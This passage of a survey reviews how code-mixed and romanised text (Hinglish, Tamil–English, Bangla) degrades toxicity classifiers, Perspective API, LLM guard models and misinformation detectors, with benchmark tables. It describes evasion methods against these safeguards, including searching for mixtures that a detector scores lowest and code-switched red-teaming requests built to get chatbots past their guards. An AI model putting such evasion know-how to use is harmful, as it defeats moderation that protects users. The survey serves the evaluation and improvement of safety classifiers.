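Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues made one mixed version of each text and didn't choose it to fool the detector. An attacker could search many versions for the one the detector scores lowest. In Tan and Joty's attacks on natural language inference models, this kind of search reduced accuracy far more than random mixing did.

In the Tamil–English data, a single random mixture got about 0.8% of the previously stopped hateful texts past the system. If each new mixture of a text had an independent 0.8% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed roughly 55% of the time. But the attempts wouldn't be independent. The 11 or so texts that got through may have been borderline, or may have lost their hateful meaning in the mixing, and the system might stop the other 1,380 however many random mixtures were tried. A directed search could do much better than random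 attempts. The true chance of success within 100 attempts could therefore lie almost anywhere between 1% and 100%.

Shen and colleagues searched for versions of the English texts that would evade detection, changing letters, words and sentences instead of code-mixing. Their most effective attack succeeded about 97% of the time. Becker and colleagues repeated part of this work and found OpenAI's newer moderation model only slightly more robust than its predecessor. The Tamil–English system is therefore unlikely to withstand a determined search, but its three-way routing makes evasion harder. A hateful text that scores 0.95 must fall below 0.80 to avoid an automatic flag, and below 0.031 to avoid human review as well.

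## Perspective API and its support for Hinglish

The detector in the Tamil–English test was trained only on English text. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, trained a model for Perspective API, its toxicity-scoring service, partly on Hinglish, by which it means a mix of English and Hindi in Latin letters. The model launched on 9 December 2021 and ranks naturally mixed comments much better than Perspective's older models did. Jigsaw's paper on the model includes no test against text mixed deliberately to fool it. Little time remains for such a test, because the service closes on 31 December 2026.

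Perspective has been free since its launch in 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hinglish is one of 18 supported languages. According to Jigsaw (2021), the service was handling 500 million requests a day in February 2021, before it supported Hinglish.

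### How the model reads text

Jigsaw used to train a separate model for each language, an approach poorly suited to comments that mix languages. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the single multilingual model that replaced them, called UTC ("unified toxic content classification").

UTC has no fixed vocabulary of subword tokens. It reads bytes, the small numbers in which computers store text. A Latin letter takes one byte and a Devanagari letter three. There are only 256 possible bytes, so no spelling can fall outside the vocabulary, but a single byte means very little and the sequences are long. The first part of the model therefore groups the bytes into blocks, using a design called Charformer:

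1. Turn each byte into a list of numbers (a vector) and blend it with its neighbours.
2. Cut the text into blocks of one byte, then separately into blocks of two, three and four, and give each block one vector.
3. Score every block with a function that the model learns in training.
4. At each position, combine the four blocks that cover it, giving more weight to those with higher scores.
5. Average neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence.

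If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the scores of the four blocks at one position and *X*₁ to *X*₄ are their vectors, the fourth step computes

*w*ᵢ = exp(*p*ᵢ) / (exp(*p*₁) + … + exp(*p*₄)),  *X̂* = *w*₁*X*₁ + … + *w*₄*X*₄.

Suppose the text is just *barbadi*. The second *b* belongs to the blocks *b*, *rb*, *bad* and *barb*. If the model scores these 0, 1, 2 and 1, their weights are 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 and 0.20, so *bad* contributes most to that position. This needn't make the model treat the word as English, because later layers process the whole sentence. Unlike a subword vocabulary, which stays fixed, the scores change during training, so the model can learn which groupings help it detect toxicity.

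This should help with romanised text. If someone types *barbaadi* instead of *barbadi*, a subword tokenizer may produce different fragments with unrelated vectors, whereas UTC still receives mostly the same letters in the same order. The protection is only partial, because the extra *a* shifts the later block boundaries, so the block *bad* becomes *baa* even though *barb* stays the same.

UTC reads text as bytes, but it still has to learn from data that *byaah* means "wedding". Jigsaw pretrained it on an equal mixture of multilingual web text and about 4.6 billion comments and messages, some of which Perspective's clients had submitted. Jigsaw then fine-tuned the model on 38 million labelled comments in 18 languages, mostly English but with some romanised Hindi.

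### Scores on mixed comments

Lees and colleagues built two test sets of mixed-language comments by filtering larger sets, one from a public Kaggle competition on multilingual toxicity and the other from Perspective's own traffic. They kept a comment if a language detector assigned at least 25% of its content to each of two or more languages.

| Language | Kaggle set | Perspective set |
|---|---|---|
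| English | 1,658 | 31,101 |
| Portuguese | 474 | 12,499 |
| Romanised Hindi | not listed | 8,520 |
| Indonesian | not listed | 6,589 |
| Spanish | 356 | 417 |
| Italian | 353 | among "others" |
| French | 307 | among "others" |
| Russian | 147 | 636 |
| All comments | 1,664 | 32,196 |

The language counts add up to about twice the number of comments, so nearly every comment paired English with one other language.

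The researchers compared two sizes of UTC with the older Perspective models and three subword models. The subword models were an mBERT that Jigsaw had pretrained on its own comments, with a matching vocabulary, and two versions of mT5, a Google model pretrained on web text in over 100 languages. The researchers fine-tuned all but the older Perspective models in the same way on Perspective's labelled comments. Jigsaw deployed the larger UTC.

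The scores are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen toxic comment as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The Hinglish column comes from the main multilingual test, which didn't select comments for code-mixing.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Hinglish | Kaggle, mixed | Perspective, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Perspective | – | – | 0.7516 | 0.7163 |
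| Jigsaw's mBERT | 235 | 0.832 | 0.9243 | 0.8106 |
| mT5-small | 148 | 0.962 | 0.9289 | 0.8661 |
| mT5-base | 278 | 0.967 | 0.9393 | 0.8730 |
| UTC, smaller | 102 | 0.954 | 0.9191 | 0.8755 |
| UTC, larger | 268 | 0.968 | 0.9446 | 0.9023 |

On mixed-language comments from Perspective's traffic, the older models put 28% of toxic–harmless pairs in the wrong order, while the deployed model got about 10% wrong. That was a large improvement for Perspective's users, but much of it came from adding support for Hinglish and Indonesian, which the older service had no models for. For each comment, the researchers requested the model for its main language, or the English model if Perspective didn't support that language.

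Comparing the larger UTC with mT5-base, which is about the same size, is a fairer test of the design. UTC beat mT5-base by 0.005 on the Kaggle comments and by 0.029 on Perspective's. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading bytes, because half of UTC's pretraining text was comments and messages, while mT5 had only web text. On Hinglish the two models nearly tied, and the smaller UTC did worse than mT5-small, so a subword model could evidently have supported Hinglish about as well.

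Mixing itself seems to have lowered the newer models' scores very little. In the Perspective set, English was mixed mainly with Portuguese, romanised Hindi and Indonesian. The deployed model's ordinary scores for these three languages (0.888, 0.968 and 0.819) average 0.896 when weighted by their numbers of comments, and it scored 0.902 on the mixed comments. For the smaller UTC and both mT5 models, the two figures agree to within about 0.001. Only Jigsaw's mBERT scored clearly lower on the mixed comments than its average, at 0.811 against 0.848. The comparison is rough, because AUCs for separate languages don't strictly average into an AUC for the whole set, but it suggests that the other language, rather than the mixing, was the main difficulty.

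These results are weaker evidence about light mixing. The 25% rule excludes an English comment with one Hindi noun, and the average Hindi–English tweet in the sentiment attack would probably have failed it too. The rule also admits a comment with one sentence in English and the next in Portuguese. Lees and colleagues acknowledge that English and other languages written in Latin letters dominate both sets, and they give no separate score for English mixed with Hindi.

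### The obfuscation test

In a different experiment, the researchers deliberately misspelled English comments by randomly replacing letters with similar-looking characters or strings and sometimes deleting vowels. They changed between 0% and 50% of the letters, in steps of 10 percentage points, and tested the models without retraining them.

mT5-small, Jigsaw's mBERT, the older Perspective model and the smaller UTC performed similarly on clean text. All of them got worse as more letters were changed, but UTC scored highest at every level from 10% upwards. After extra training on comments with 30% of their letters changed, UTC returned to its original AUC of about 0.860. The same training brought mT5-small to 0.845, still 0.021 below its score on clean text.

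This is better evidence for reading text as bytes than any of the code-switching tests, but it concerns only English spelling. Romanised Hindi varies in a different way, since *kya* and *kia* are both ordinary spellings and neither replaces a letter with a symbol. The Hinglish comments presumably included plenty of this variation, and subword models did about as well on them as byte-level ones.

The replacements were also random, so the test doesn't show how well UTC would resist changes chosen to fool it. The attack on Hindi–English and Bengali–English sentiment classifiers did choose its changes to fool each model, and it cut the F1 score of a network that read single letters by more than half. UTC might resist better, because that network was much smaller and had no comparable pretraining.

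### Searched-for mixing and thresholds

Both code-switching tests used comments as people posted them or as Jigsaw translated them. Lees and colleagues didn't search for mixtures that would lower a toxic comment's score. An AUC of 0.90 on natural comments is weak evidence of how UTC would perform against such a search.

Perspective returns the score itself, which provides the feedback needed to search for adversarial text. A website that uses Perspective can hide the score from its commenters, but until February 2026 commenters could request access to Perspective themselves.

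Callers must name a language with each request. At launch, all requests for the ten new languages went to the larger UTC, so a mixed comment reached the same model whether the caller labelled it Hindi or Hinglish. If the caller labelled it English, the standard scores still came from an older model, and UTC was available only as an experimental option. Traffic for the new languages was light at first, averaging about 15 requests a second, or 1.3 million a day, across all ten.

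The website still has to choose a threshold, and the AUC doesn't help with that. Hinglish scores could all be shifted, like the German scores that Nogara and colleagues studied, without changing the AUC. Jigsaw's paper gives neither miss rates nor false-flag rates for Hinglish.

### An independent test from the month of the launch

*HateCheckHIn* offers some outside evidence on how often Perspective misses hateful text. Besides the mixed sentences described earlier, Das and colleagues tested 310 hateful sentences written entirely in romanised Hindi. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective missed 75% of them, compared with 30% of hateful sentences in ordinary Hindi script. It missed 70% across all six types of test that mixed languages or scripts.

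It is unclear which model produced these results. The researchers ran the test in December 2021, the month of the launch, but do not report the day or the language they specified in their requests. Perspective recognised 93% of direct threats in Hindi script and correctly passed 97% of neutral sentences about the same groups. An English model would be very unlikely to do that, so UTC may already have been in use.

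If so, a miss rate of 75% seems odd given an AUC of 0.968 for Hinglish. Low scores for all sentences could explain it, since they would put most sentences below 0.5 without changing their ranking. The test sentences were also hate speech written for the test, some of it without rude words, whereas Jigsaw's annotators had labelled toxicity in comments.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites an even starker finding by Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. That finding probably predates UTC, and apparently Perspective did not yet support Hindi, so it does not show how the later model performs.

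### The closure

Jigsaw will end the service after 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its stated reason is that AI has advanced and fewer people now need a standalone toxicity tool. Websites will have to choose a replacement, probably a newer language model, and set their thresholds again.

Researchers lose the means to check earlier results. Hartmann and colleagues found 223 papers that used Perspective as a baseline, a measuring tool or a filter for training data. Repeating those measurements was already difficult, because Jigsaw retrained its models without version numbers or a full record of changes. In one case they describe, researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic,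 which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The same rescoring changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark.

A change like that could easily be mistaken for an effect of code-mixing. If one team scored English comments in 2021 and another scored mixed versions in 2023, the difference in scores would reflect both the mixing and two years of retraining. Separating the two effects would require scoring both versions at the same time, which will be impossible after December.

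Between 22 May and 28 August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 datasets through Perspective and published an archive of the scores for 5.9 million texts. The archive lists the time of each request instead of a version number. It includes *HateCheckHIn*, so anyone can work out how many of that dataset's romanised and mixed sentences the 2026 service missed. But nobody can tell from the new scores which model was in use in December 2021, and the archive contains neither of Jigsaw's code-switching test sets, one of which, the Perspective set, is also proprietary.

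An archive can't score new sentences either, so once the service closes, nobody will be able to run an adversarial search against UTC unless Jigsaw releases the model. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to publish the model versions for each language, the annotation guidelines and the remaining score distributions.

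## Safety classifiers built on large language models

Chatbot developers often use a second language model, called a guard model, to check what users ask and what the chatbot answers. Most guard models are much larger than the encoders in the earlier experiments, and the best lose only a few points on mixed-language text. They do far worse on Hindi and Bangla written in Latin letters, which is how many people write these languages when they mix them with English. None of the studies in this section searched for mixtures that would defeat a particular guard model.

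### What a guard model reads and returns

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, describe a typical guard. It reads a user's request and, if there is one, the chatbot's reply. It then answers five questions:

- Is the request harmful?
- If so, which categories of a fixed safety policy does it violate?
- Is the reply harmful?
- If so, which categories does it violate?
- Did the chatbot refuse the request?

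The guard answers in text, but a developer can also use the probability it assigns to "harmful" as a score. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models to make three versions, two with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 0.5 billion. They used 1.91 million training examples in 17 languages. About three-quarters came from an English dataset and its machine translations, and the rest came from real conversations with chatbots.

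A social media post does harm when people read it, whereas a request to a chatbot does harm mainly if the chatbot complies. A polite request can therefore be more dangerous than a rude one. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026), a study of Bangla requests, puts insults that don't ask for harmful help in a separate "offensive" class, to which the chatbot should give a useful or safe reply, though a social media platform might well remove the same words.

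A request to a chatbot also doesn't have to be readable by other people. Only the chatbot has to process it, and it may handle dozens of languages, so Tan and Joty's many-language attacks might work there even though few people on a social network could read them.

### Scores on mixed-language requests

Several studies use Code-Switching Red-Teaming (CSRT), a set of mixed-language requests meant to draw unsafe answers from chatbots. Kumar and colleagues ran their guards and several others on CSRT and on English versions of the same requests. They did the same with Aegis, an English safety dataset that also has translated and mixed-language versions. The table gives the F1 scores.

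| Guard | CSRT, English | CSRT, mixed | Aegis, English | Aegis, translated | Aegis, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (Qwen, 7B) | 94.10 | 88.55 | 87.85 | 83.00 | 85.13 |
| PolyGuard (Ministral, 8B) | 95.19 | 90.02 | 86.96 | 81.18 | 83.81 |
| PolyGuard (0.5B) | 94.39 | 84.13 | 84.71 | 72.89 | 80.32 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.66 | 79.83 | 67.39 | 62.15 | 66.86 |
| MD-Judge | 91.21 | 50.00 | 82.98 | 42.54 | 74.06 |
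| OpenAI's moderation service | 82.83 | 74.24 | 73.30 | 63.82 | 68.14 |
| Google's moderation service | 83.14 | 82.19 | 74.54 | 73.60 | 72.89 |
| Perspective API | 53.79 | 32.52 | 31.15 | 26.11 | 27.26 |

On CSRT, the two larger PolyGuard models lost between 5 and 6 points, and the smallest lost about 10. Kumar and colleagues write that only Meta's Llama Guard 3 avoided a considerable drop, but in their results Google's service was nearly as stable, losing one or two points depending on which of two sets of automatic labels they used.

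Llama Guard 3 scored low with or without code-mixing. Mixing lowered the scores of the larger PolyGuard models, but they still scored at least 8 points higher than Llama Guard 3 on mixed requests. Llama Guard 3 may have missed many of the same requests in both versions, which would have limited how many additional misses mixing could cause.

F1 makes the losses look smaller than they are. If every request in a test is harmful, precision is always 1, and an F1 score of *F* corresponds to a miss rate of

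2(1 − *F*) / (2 − *F*).

This formula is approximate because the automatic labels may count a few CSRT requests as harmless. By this formula, the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard's miss rate on CSRT rose from about 11% to about 21%, MD-Judge's rose from 16% to 67%, and Llama Guard 3's stayed at about 34%. A test like this also barely measures false flags, because a guard that flagged everything would get a nearly perfect score.

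Mixing did less harm on Aegis, where the same PolyGuard lost 2.7 points. Every guard except Google's did better on the mixed version than on the fully translated one, probably because mixed text keeps some English, which helps a guard trained largely on English. The gap was clearest for MD-Judge, which scored 83 on English, 74 on mixed text and 43 on translations.

Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) built MrGuard, a guard that writes an explanation before its verdict. They made their own mixed-language test with the CSRT method and averaged the scores over several language combinations.

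| Guard | Explains its verdict | English | Mixed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | yes | 98.22 | 96.68 | 1.54 |
| GuardReasoner | yes | 95.35 | 92.95 | 2.40 |
| Llama Guard 3 | no | 80.68 | 77.12 | 3.56 |
| WildGuard | no | 95.17 | 81.83 | 13.34 |
| DuoGuard | no | 90.62 | 71.22 | 19.40 |
| Aegis 2.0 | no | 86.69 | 45.59 | 41.10 |

The most informative comparison is between MrGuard and Aegis 2.0, because both started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the same 30,000 English examples. For MrGuard, Yang and colleagues added the explanations, about 6,000 examples in other languages, and a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. They did not test the three additions separately on mixed text. GuardReasoner was trained on English examples alone and still lost only 2.4 points, so the explanations probably matter a good deal. They may train the guard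 to interpret a request before labelling it.

Llama Guard 3's score did not drop in one of the two studies but fell by 3.6 points in the other. Differences between the studies' code-mixed requests could easily explain this.

The highest published CSRT scores in this group come from a much smaller model, CREST (Bansal and Mishra, 2025). It is a version of XLM-R, an encoder that Tan and Joty's attacks easily fooled, fine-tuned on safety examples in 13 languages. Its two variants scored 93.22 and 92.49, compared with 90.59 for a PolyGuard model and 76.86 for Llama Guard 3. *CREST* reports no score for the English versions of the same requests, so the effect of mixing on the model is unknown.

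Part of CREST's score may also come from flagging too readily. On XSTest, which tests whether guards wrongly flag harmless requests, its F1 scores were only 67 and 70. Bansal and Mishra, who work at the company Repello AI, have released only the smaller version.

With the right training, an encoder can score well on mixed-language requests, but a good score on a fixed set of requests doesn't mean it would withstand an attack like Bumblebee.

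### Translating before judging

Another approach is to translate everything into English first. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built a system that works in three steps:

1. A language detector sends English text straight to the judge and all other text to a translator.
2. The translator, a model that they trained on 132 languages, turns the text into English.
3. The judge, a language model with 3 billion parameters, writes a short assessment, labels the text safe or unsafe, and names any category of harm.

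Translation would correct both errors in the earlier film site example. "The film was *paise ki barbadi*" would become "The film was a waste of money", which contains the word that the classifier detects. In the other review, *ke bad* would become "after" and no longer look like the English "bad". Translation also puts all scores on one scale, so the operator can use a single threshold.

A translator can lose the meaning of slang and wordplay. "Mera dil garden garden ho gaya" is a Hindi–English joke that means "I was delighted". It swaps the English word "garden" into the Hindi idiom *dil bagh bagh ho gaya*, and a literal translation, "my heart became garden garden", makes little sense. Abusive slang can lose its meaning in the same way. Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge that their system has trouble with slang and culturally specific harm, partly because it was trained on machine translations.

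The first step is particularly weak on code-mixed text. If the detector classifies "The film was paise ki barbadi" as English, the sentence goes to the judge untranslated. The detector can recognise a prompt made up of whole questions in different languages and translate each question separately, but this doesn't help when the language changes within a sentence.

Upadhayay and Behzadan tested X-Guard on 500 chatbot replies that they had machine-translated into 132 languages. Accuracy was 97.20% for the English originals and 70.38% over all the languages, and they traced the low scores in several languages to failed translations. A rough calculation gives an idea of how often translation failed. Suppose the judge is right 97.2% of the time when the translation is usable and guesses, with 50% accuracy, when it isn't. If *q* is the share of usable translations, then

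0.972*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.704,

which gives *q* ≈ 0.43. Fewer than half of the translations would have been usable. The true share could be quite different, since the judge probably doesn't guess evenly when it reads garbled text.

X-Guard's results varied even among major languages. It classified 85.0% of the Hindi replies correctly, compared with 72.8% for Llama Guard 3, which classifies the Hindi without translating it. In French, X-Guard scored 70.4% and Llama Guard 3 scored 87.2%, even though X-Guard's translator had already been trained on French before Upadhayay and Behzadan trained it further.

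On 100 prompts made of whole questions in Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese, X-Guard classified 83% correctly and Llama Guard 3 classified 62% correctly. This is a good result for splitting a prompt and translating its parts, but X-Guard has no published score for code-mixing within a sentence. The closest evidence is in *Going PLACES*, where translating mixed prompts into English barely changed the number that Perspective flagged.

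### Implicit hate in eleven languages

The tests so far use chatbot requests and mostly measure misses. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran guard models on hate speech and measured both misses and false alarms. They used HateCheck, a collection of short English test sentences, and its counterparts in ten other languages, which native speakers wrote or checked. The Hindi sentences are in Latin letters.

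The researchers took two groups of sentences from each language. One contained 138 to 145 examples of implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs, swearing or open insults. The other contained 882 to 973 harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it, or friendly remarks with a swear word. A system that reacts to particular words tends to misclassify both groups.

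They tested five systems that anyone can download:

- a list of offensive words;
- an older kind of toxicity classifier, built on XLM-R;
- the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, a guard whose developers report that it covers 119 languages;
- the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard;
- the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard.

The table compares English with romanised Hindi. The last two columns give the AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5. The word list gives no score for ranking sentences, so its figures, like the annotators', are balanced accuracies, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless sentences classified correctly. For yes-or-no decisions, balanced accuracy equals the AUC.

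| System | Hate missed (%), English | Hate missed (%), Hindi | Harmless flagged (%), English | Harmless flagged (%), Hindi | AUC, English | AUC, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 60.7 | 100.0 | 52.7 | 0.0 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 42.1 | 18.6 | 51.8 | 57.7 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 15.0 | 72.1 | 41.3 | 22.7 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 8.6 | 77.1 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
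| PolyGuard | 0.7 | 40.0 | 60.7 | 56.7 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Native-speaking annotators | – | – | – | – | 0.99 | 0.92 |

All three guards hardly distinguished hateful romanised Hindi from harmless romanised Hindi. PolyGuard flagged 60% of the hateful sentences and 57% of the harmless ones, and the larger Qwen3Guard flagged 23% and 20%. Changing the threshold would not help much because the two groups get such similar scores. Native speakers reached 0.92, so the sentences themselves were clear enough.

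The toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the hateful sentences in romanised Hindi but flagged 57.7% of the harmless ones. Its AUC of 0.64 was the highest of the five systems in this language but far below the annotators' score.

False-flag rates alone would be misleading. The word list flagged no harmless Hindi sentences because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari and match nothing written in Latin letters. All three guards also flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, but they missed the most hate in Hindi too.

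Larger guards did better in most languages. In nine of the eleven, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it did not rise. PolyGuard's training data included both languages, but its Hindi examples were probably mostly in Devanagari, since machine translation normally produces that script.

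Part of the gap between languages could be luck, because each language has only about 20 sentence patterns for implicit hate, and the worst of eleven noisy results will look bad even if the languages don't really differ. Sabadin and colleagues therefore estimated the gap between the best and worst languages that chance would produce if a system treated all languages equally. For miss rates, this expected gap was about 23 points for each Qwen3Guard model and 13 for PolyGuard. The observed gaps were too large to be chance, at 57 and 69 points for the Qwen3Guard models and 39 for PolyGuard.

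In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system performed reliably worse than the native-speaking annotators. Three of the four exceptions were guards tested in French, where the annotators had called 55% of the harmless sentences hateful. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems classify a message mostly by its wording instead of by what it does.

The toxicity classifier had a different problem, also seen with the German tweets. Its typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so the same threshold had very different effects in the two languages.

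The guards' developers built them to judge chatbot requests under a broad safety policy, but the study gave them hate-speech examples as if a user had typed them to a chatbot. This mismatch may explain some of the false flags, such as PolyGuard's 60.7% in English. It can't explain why PolyGuard separated the two groups so much better in English than in Hindi, because the task was the same in both. The false-flag rate also depends on the threshold. Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial", and counting those texts as flagged would raise its smaller version's false-flag rate to between 78% and 85% in ten languages.

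The second concern is a declared conflict of interest. Sabadin and Harding founded Tuteliq, which develops systems to detect harmful behaviour online, and Kingston advises the company. All three stand to gain if moderators come to see word-based detection as inadequate. However, they did not test any Tuteliq product, and they have published their code and the output for every sentence.

### Is it the mixing or the script?

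Romanised Hindi isn't necessarily code-mixed, since a sentence in Latin letters can be entirely Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues didn't test the same sentences in Devanagari or mixed with English, so their results alone can't show whether the guards struggled with the script or with Hindi in general.

Kabir and colleagues made the missing comparison for Bangla, using 2,049 requests in Bangla script and two altered versions of each. For the mixed version, a program replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu equivalents. For the romanised version, a language model rewrote the Bangla in Latin letters without changing the words. The table gives the percentage of the 1,351 unsafe requests that each model classified as safe.

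| Model | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8 | 55.5 | 61.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4 | 47.3 | 49.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2 | 46.8 | 60.7 |
| Command A+ | 49.2 | 57.9 | 87.8 |
| TigerLLM | 47.6 | 49.6 | 67.4 |

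Mixing raised PolyGuard's miss rate by 2.5 points and romanising raised it by almost 28. IndicGuard, trained for ten Indian languages, shows the same pattern. Among the six general-purpose models in the lower part of the table, the average miss rate was 47.0% for text in Bangla script, 49.1% for mixed text and 63.4% for romanised text. Llama Guard 3 is again the exception, and its score was again poor to begin with.

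*BanglaShield* opens with a request that all six general-purpose models caught in Bangla script but five missed when it was code-mixed. The averages show that this example is unusual. When requests are code-mixed, the models miss some that they caught in Bangla script, but they catch nearly as many that they had missed in that script.

The study doesn't test requests that are both mixed and romanised, although many Bangla speakers write this way online. Its mixed requests appear to keep the Bangla words in Bangla script, so the small effect of mixing in this table may not hold on platforms whose users type Bangla in Latin letters.

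The miss rates also depend on the labels. Nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests are in the "offensive" class and don't ask for harmful help, so a guard that passes them isn't clearly wrong. The safe requests are a weak test of false flags. The general-purpose models wrongly flagged only 0.8% of them, but most were product complaints that a program had turned into customer-service questions, which look nothing like hate speech and are easy to recognise as harmless. In the experiment by Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues, where the harmless texts were about the same groups as the hateful ones, mixing languages increased false flags.

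Kabir and colleagues also trained their own classifier on all three versions. It missed 0.7% of unsafe requests in Bangla script, 1.0% of mixed ones and 0.4% of romanised ones. Training on romanised text appears to help, but these figures are hard to trust because 576 of the 698 safe test requests are product complaints and none of the unsafe ones are. A classifier could therefore do very well by learning to recognise complaints.

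### General-purpose models as moderators

A platform could use a leading chatbot model instead of a specialised guard to judge each post. Whether that would work depends first on how well such models understand mixed text. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), Winata, Anugraha and colleagues asked 11 models difficult factual questions in English and in 16 mixed versions. On average, scores were about 11% lower on the mixed versions. GPT-4.1, the strongest model tested, dropped from 40.1 to 36.8.

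The models scored slightly higher when the mixed question kept English grammar (14.9 on average) than when it followed the grammar of the other language (14.4). Native speakers found questions that followed the other language's grammar more natural, rating them 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for those that kept English grammar. Tests that insert foreign words into English sentences may therefore understate the difficulty of natural mixing, though this evidence suggests only slightly.

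Winata and colleagues found no consistent difference between romanised and native script for four Indian languages, but individual models differed a great deal. On Bengali–English questions, GPT-4.1 scored 35.3 in Bengali script and 35.7 in Latin script, while the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B fell from 17.7 to 11.8. Stronger models may handle romanised text better because they were trained on more of it. Answering factual questions also requires less understanding of the text than moderation does, because a name or a date may be enough to identify the answer.

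*Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on seven tasks, including toxicity, in romanised mixtures of English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil. Claude Opus 4.6's average score across all seven tasks fell from 68.7% in English to 61.2% with the heaviest mixing, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 61.4% to 54.1%. Toxicity was one of the two weakest tasks, and most models scored below 50% on it.

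Guessing between "toxic" and "non-toxic" should give about 50%, but the models had to return the label in an exact form, so some of the failures may be answers in the wrong format or refusals to engage with the text. The scores also don't separate missed toxic texts from false flags. Even at the lightest of the three mixing levels, the toxicity texts had a mixing index of 0.85, compared with 0.004 for the inference task. The index is meant to show the share of English words that the program had replaced, so most of the toxicity text was probably romanised Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil with a little English. The low scores would then be further evidence of trouble with romanised text more than with mixing.

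The averages also need care because three models have the same results at every level, to one decimal place, which suggests a copying error in the data.

None of these tests measures evasion. Winata and colleagues measured understanding, *Indi-RomCoM* measured accuracy, and Kabir and colleagues measured how often requests were missed when each was written in one fixed mixture. CSRT contains requests meant to get past a chatbot's safeguards, but nobody selected its mixtures to fool the guard being tested, whereas Tan and Joty's programs selected mixtures to fool the model they were testing. The models tested are also no longer among the strongest available at the end of 2026.

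The weights of PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard are public, so an adversarial search against either would be easy to run. Chatbots and platforms that use these guards unchanged would be the most vulnerable to the attacks it finds.

Even if a request gets past the guard, the chatbot still has to understand it and comply. Kabir and colleagues also sent the unsafe requests to the six general-purpose models. The models responded appropriately to 78.3% of the requests in Bangla script, 77.0% of the mixed ones and 68.0% of the romanised ones. Some of the refusals were accidental. Command A+ rarely helped with harmful romanised requests, but it also responded appropriately to only 25% of the romanised requests that were just offensive, so it had probably not understood the romanised text.

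## Misinformation detection in code-mixed text

Abuse often shows in a post's wording, but a false claim can be polite, grammatical and unremarkable. Misinformation detectors therefore perform a different task from toxicity classifiers and guard models, and there is much less evidence about how code-mixing affects them. Researchers have trained detectors on code-mixed posts and tested parts of fact-checking systems on code-mixed or translated text, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that uses code-mixing to attack a misinformation detector.

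### Two kinds of detector

The simpler kind of detector is a classifier trained on posts that annotators have labelled as misinformation or not, which judges a new post from its wording. "A goldfish's memory lasts only three seconds" is a popular myth and "A goldfish's memory lasts several months" is roughly right, but their wording is almost the same. The classifier can separate them only if the myth was in its training data, or if false posts happen to share a style or topic.

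A fact-checking pipeline compares the post with outside information. It has three steps:

1. Find a claim that is worth checking.
2. Search for evidence, or for an earlier fact-check of the same claim.
3. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose someone posts the myth as "Goldfish ki yaaddasht sirf three seconds ki hoti hai", where *yaaddasht* means "memory" and *sirf* means "only". A claim finder trained on English may recognise only "goldfish" and "three seconds" and fail to flag the post. If the search can't interpret *yaaddasht*, which people also spell *yaddasht*, it may return articles about feeding goldfish. Even if it finds the sentence "Goldfish can remember things for months", the model at the last step must still recognise that this contradicts the post.

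Small losses at each step compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three steps succeeds for 95% of false English claims and that errors are independent. The pipeline then refutes 86% of those claims (0.95³). If code-mixing lowers each rate to 90%, it refutes 73%. A failure at any step will usually leave the post up, so code-mixing should mainly cause missed misinformation. False flags are also possible, for example if the search matches a true claim to a fact-check of a similar false one.

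### Luganda–English posts about COVID-19

In *Misinformation detection in Luganda-English code-mixed social media text*, Nabende, Kabiito and colleagues (2021) built a classifier that detects misinformation from the wording of posts in Luganda, the most widely spoken indigenous language of Uganda. They had planned to collect only Luganda posts, but found so much switching into English that they included mixed posts too.

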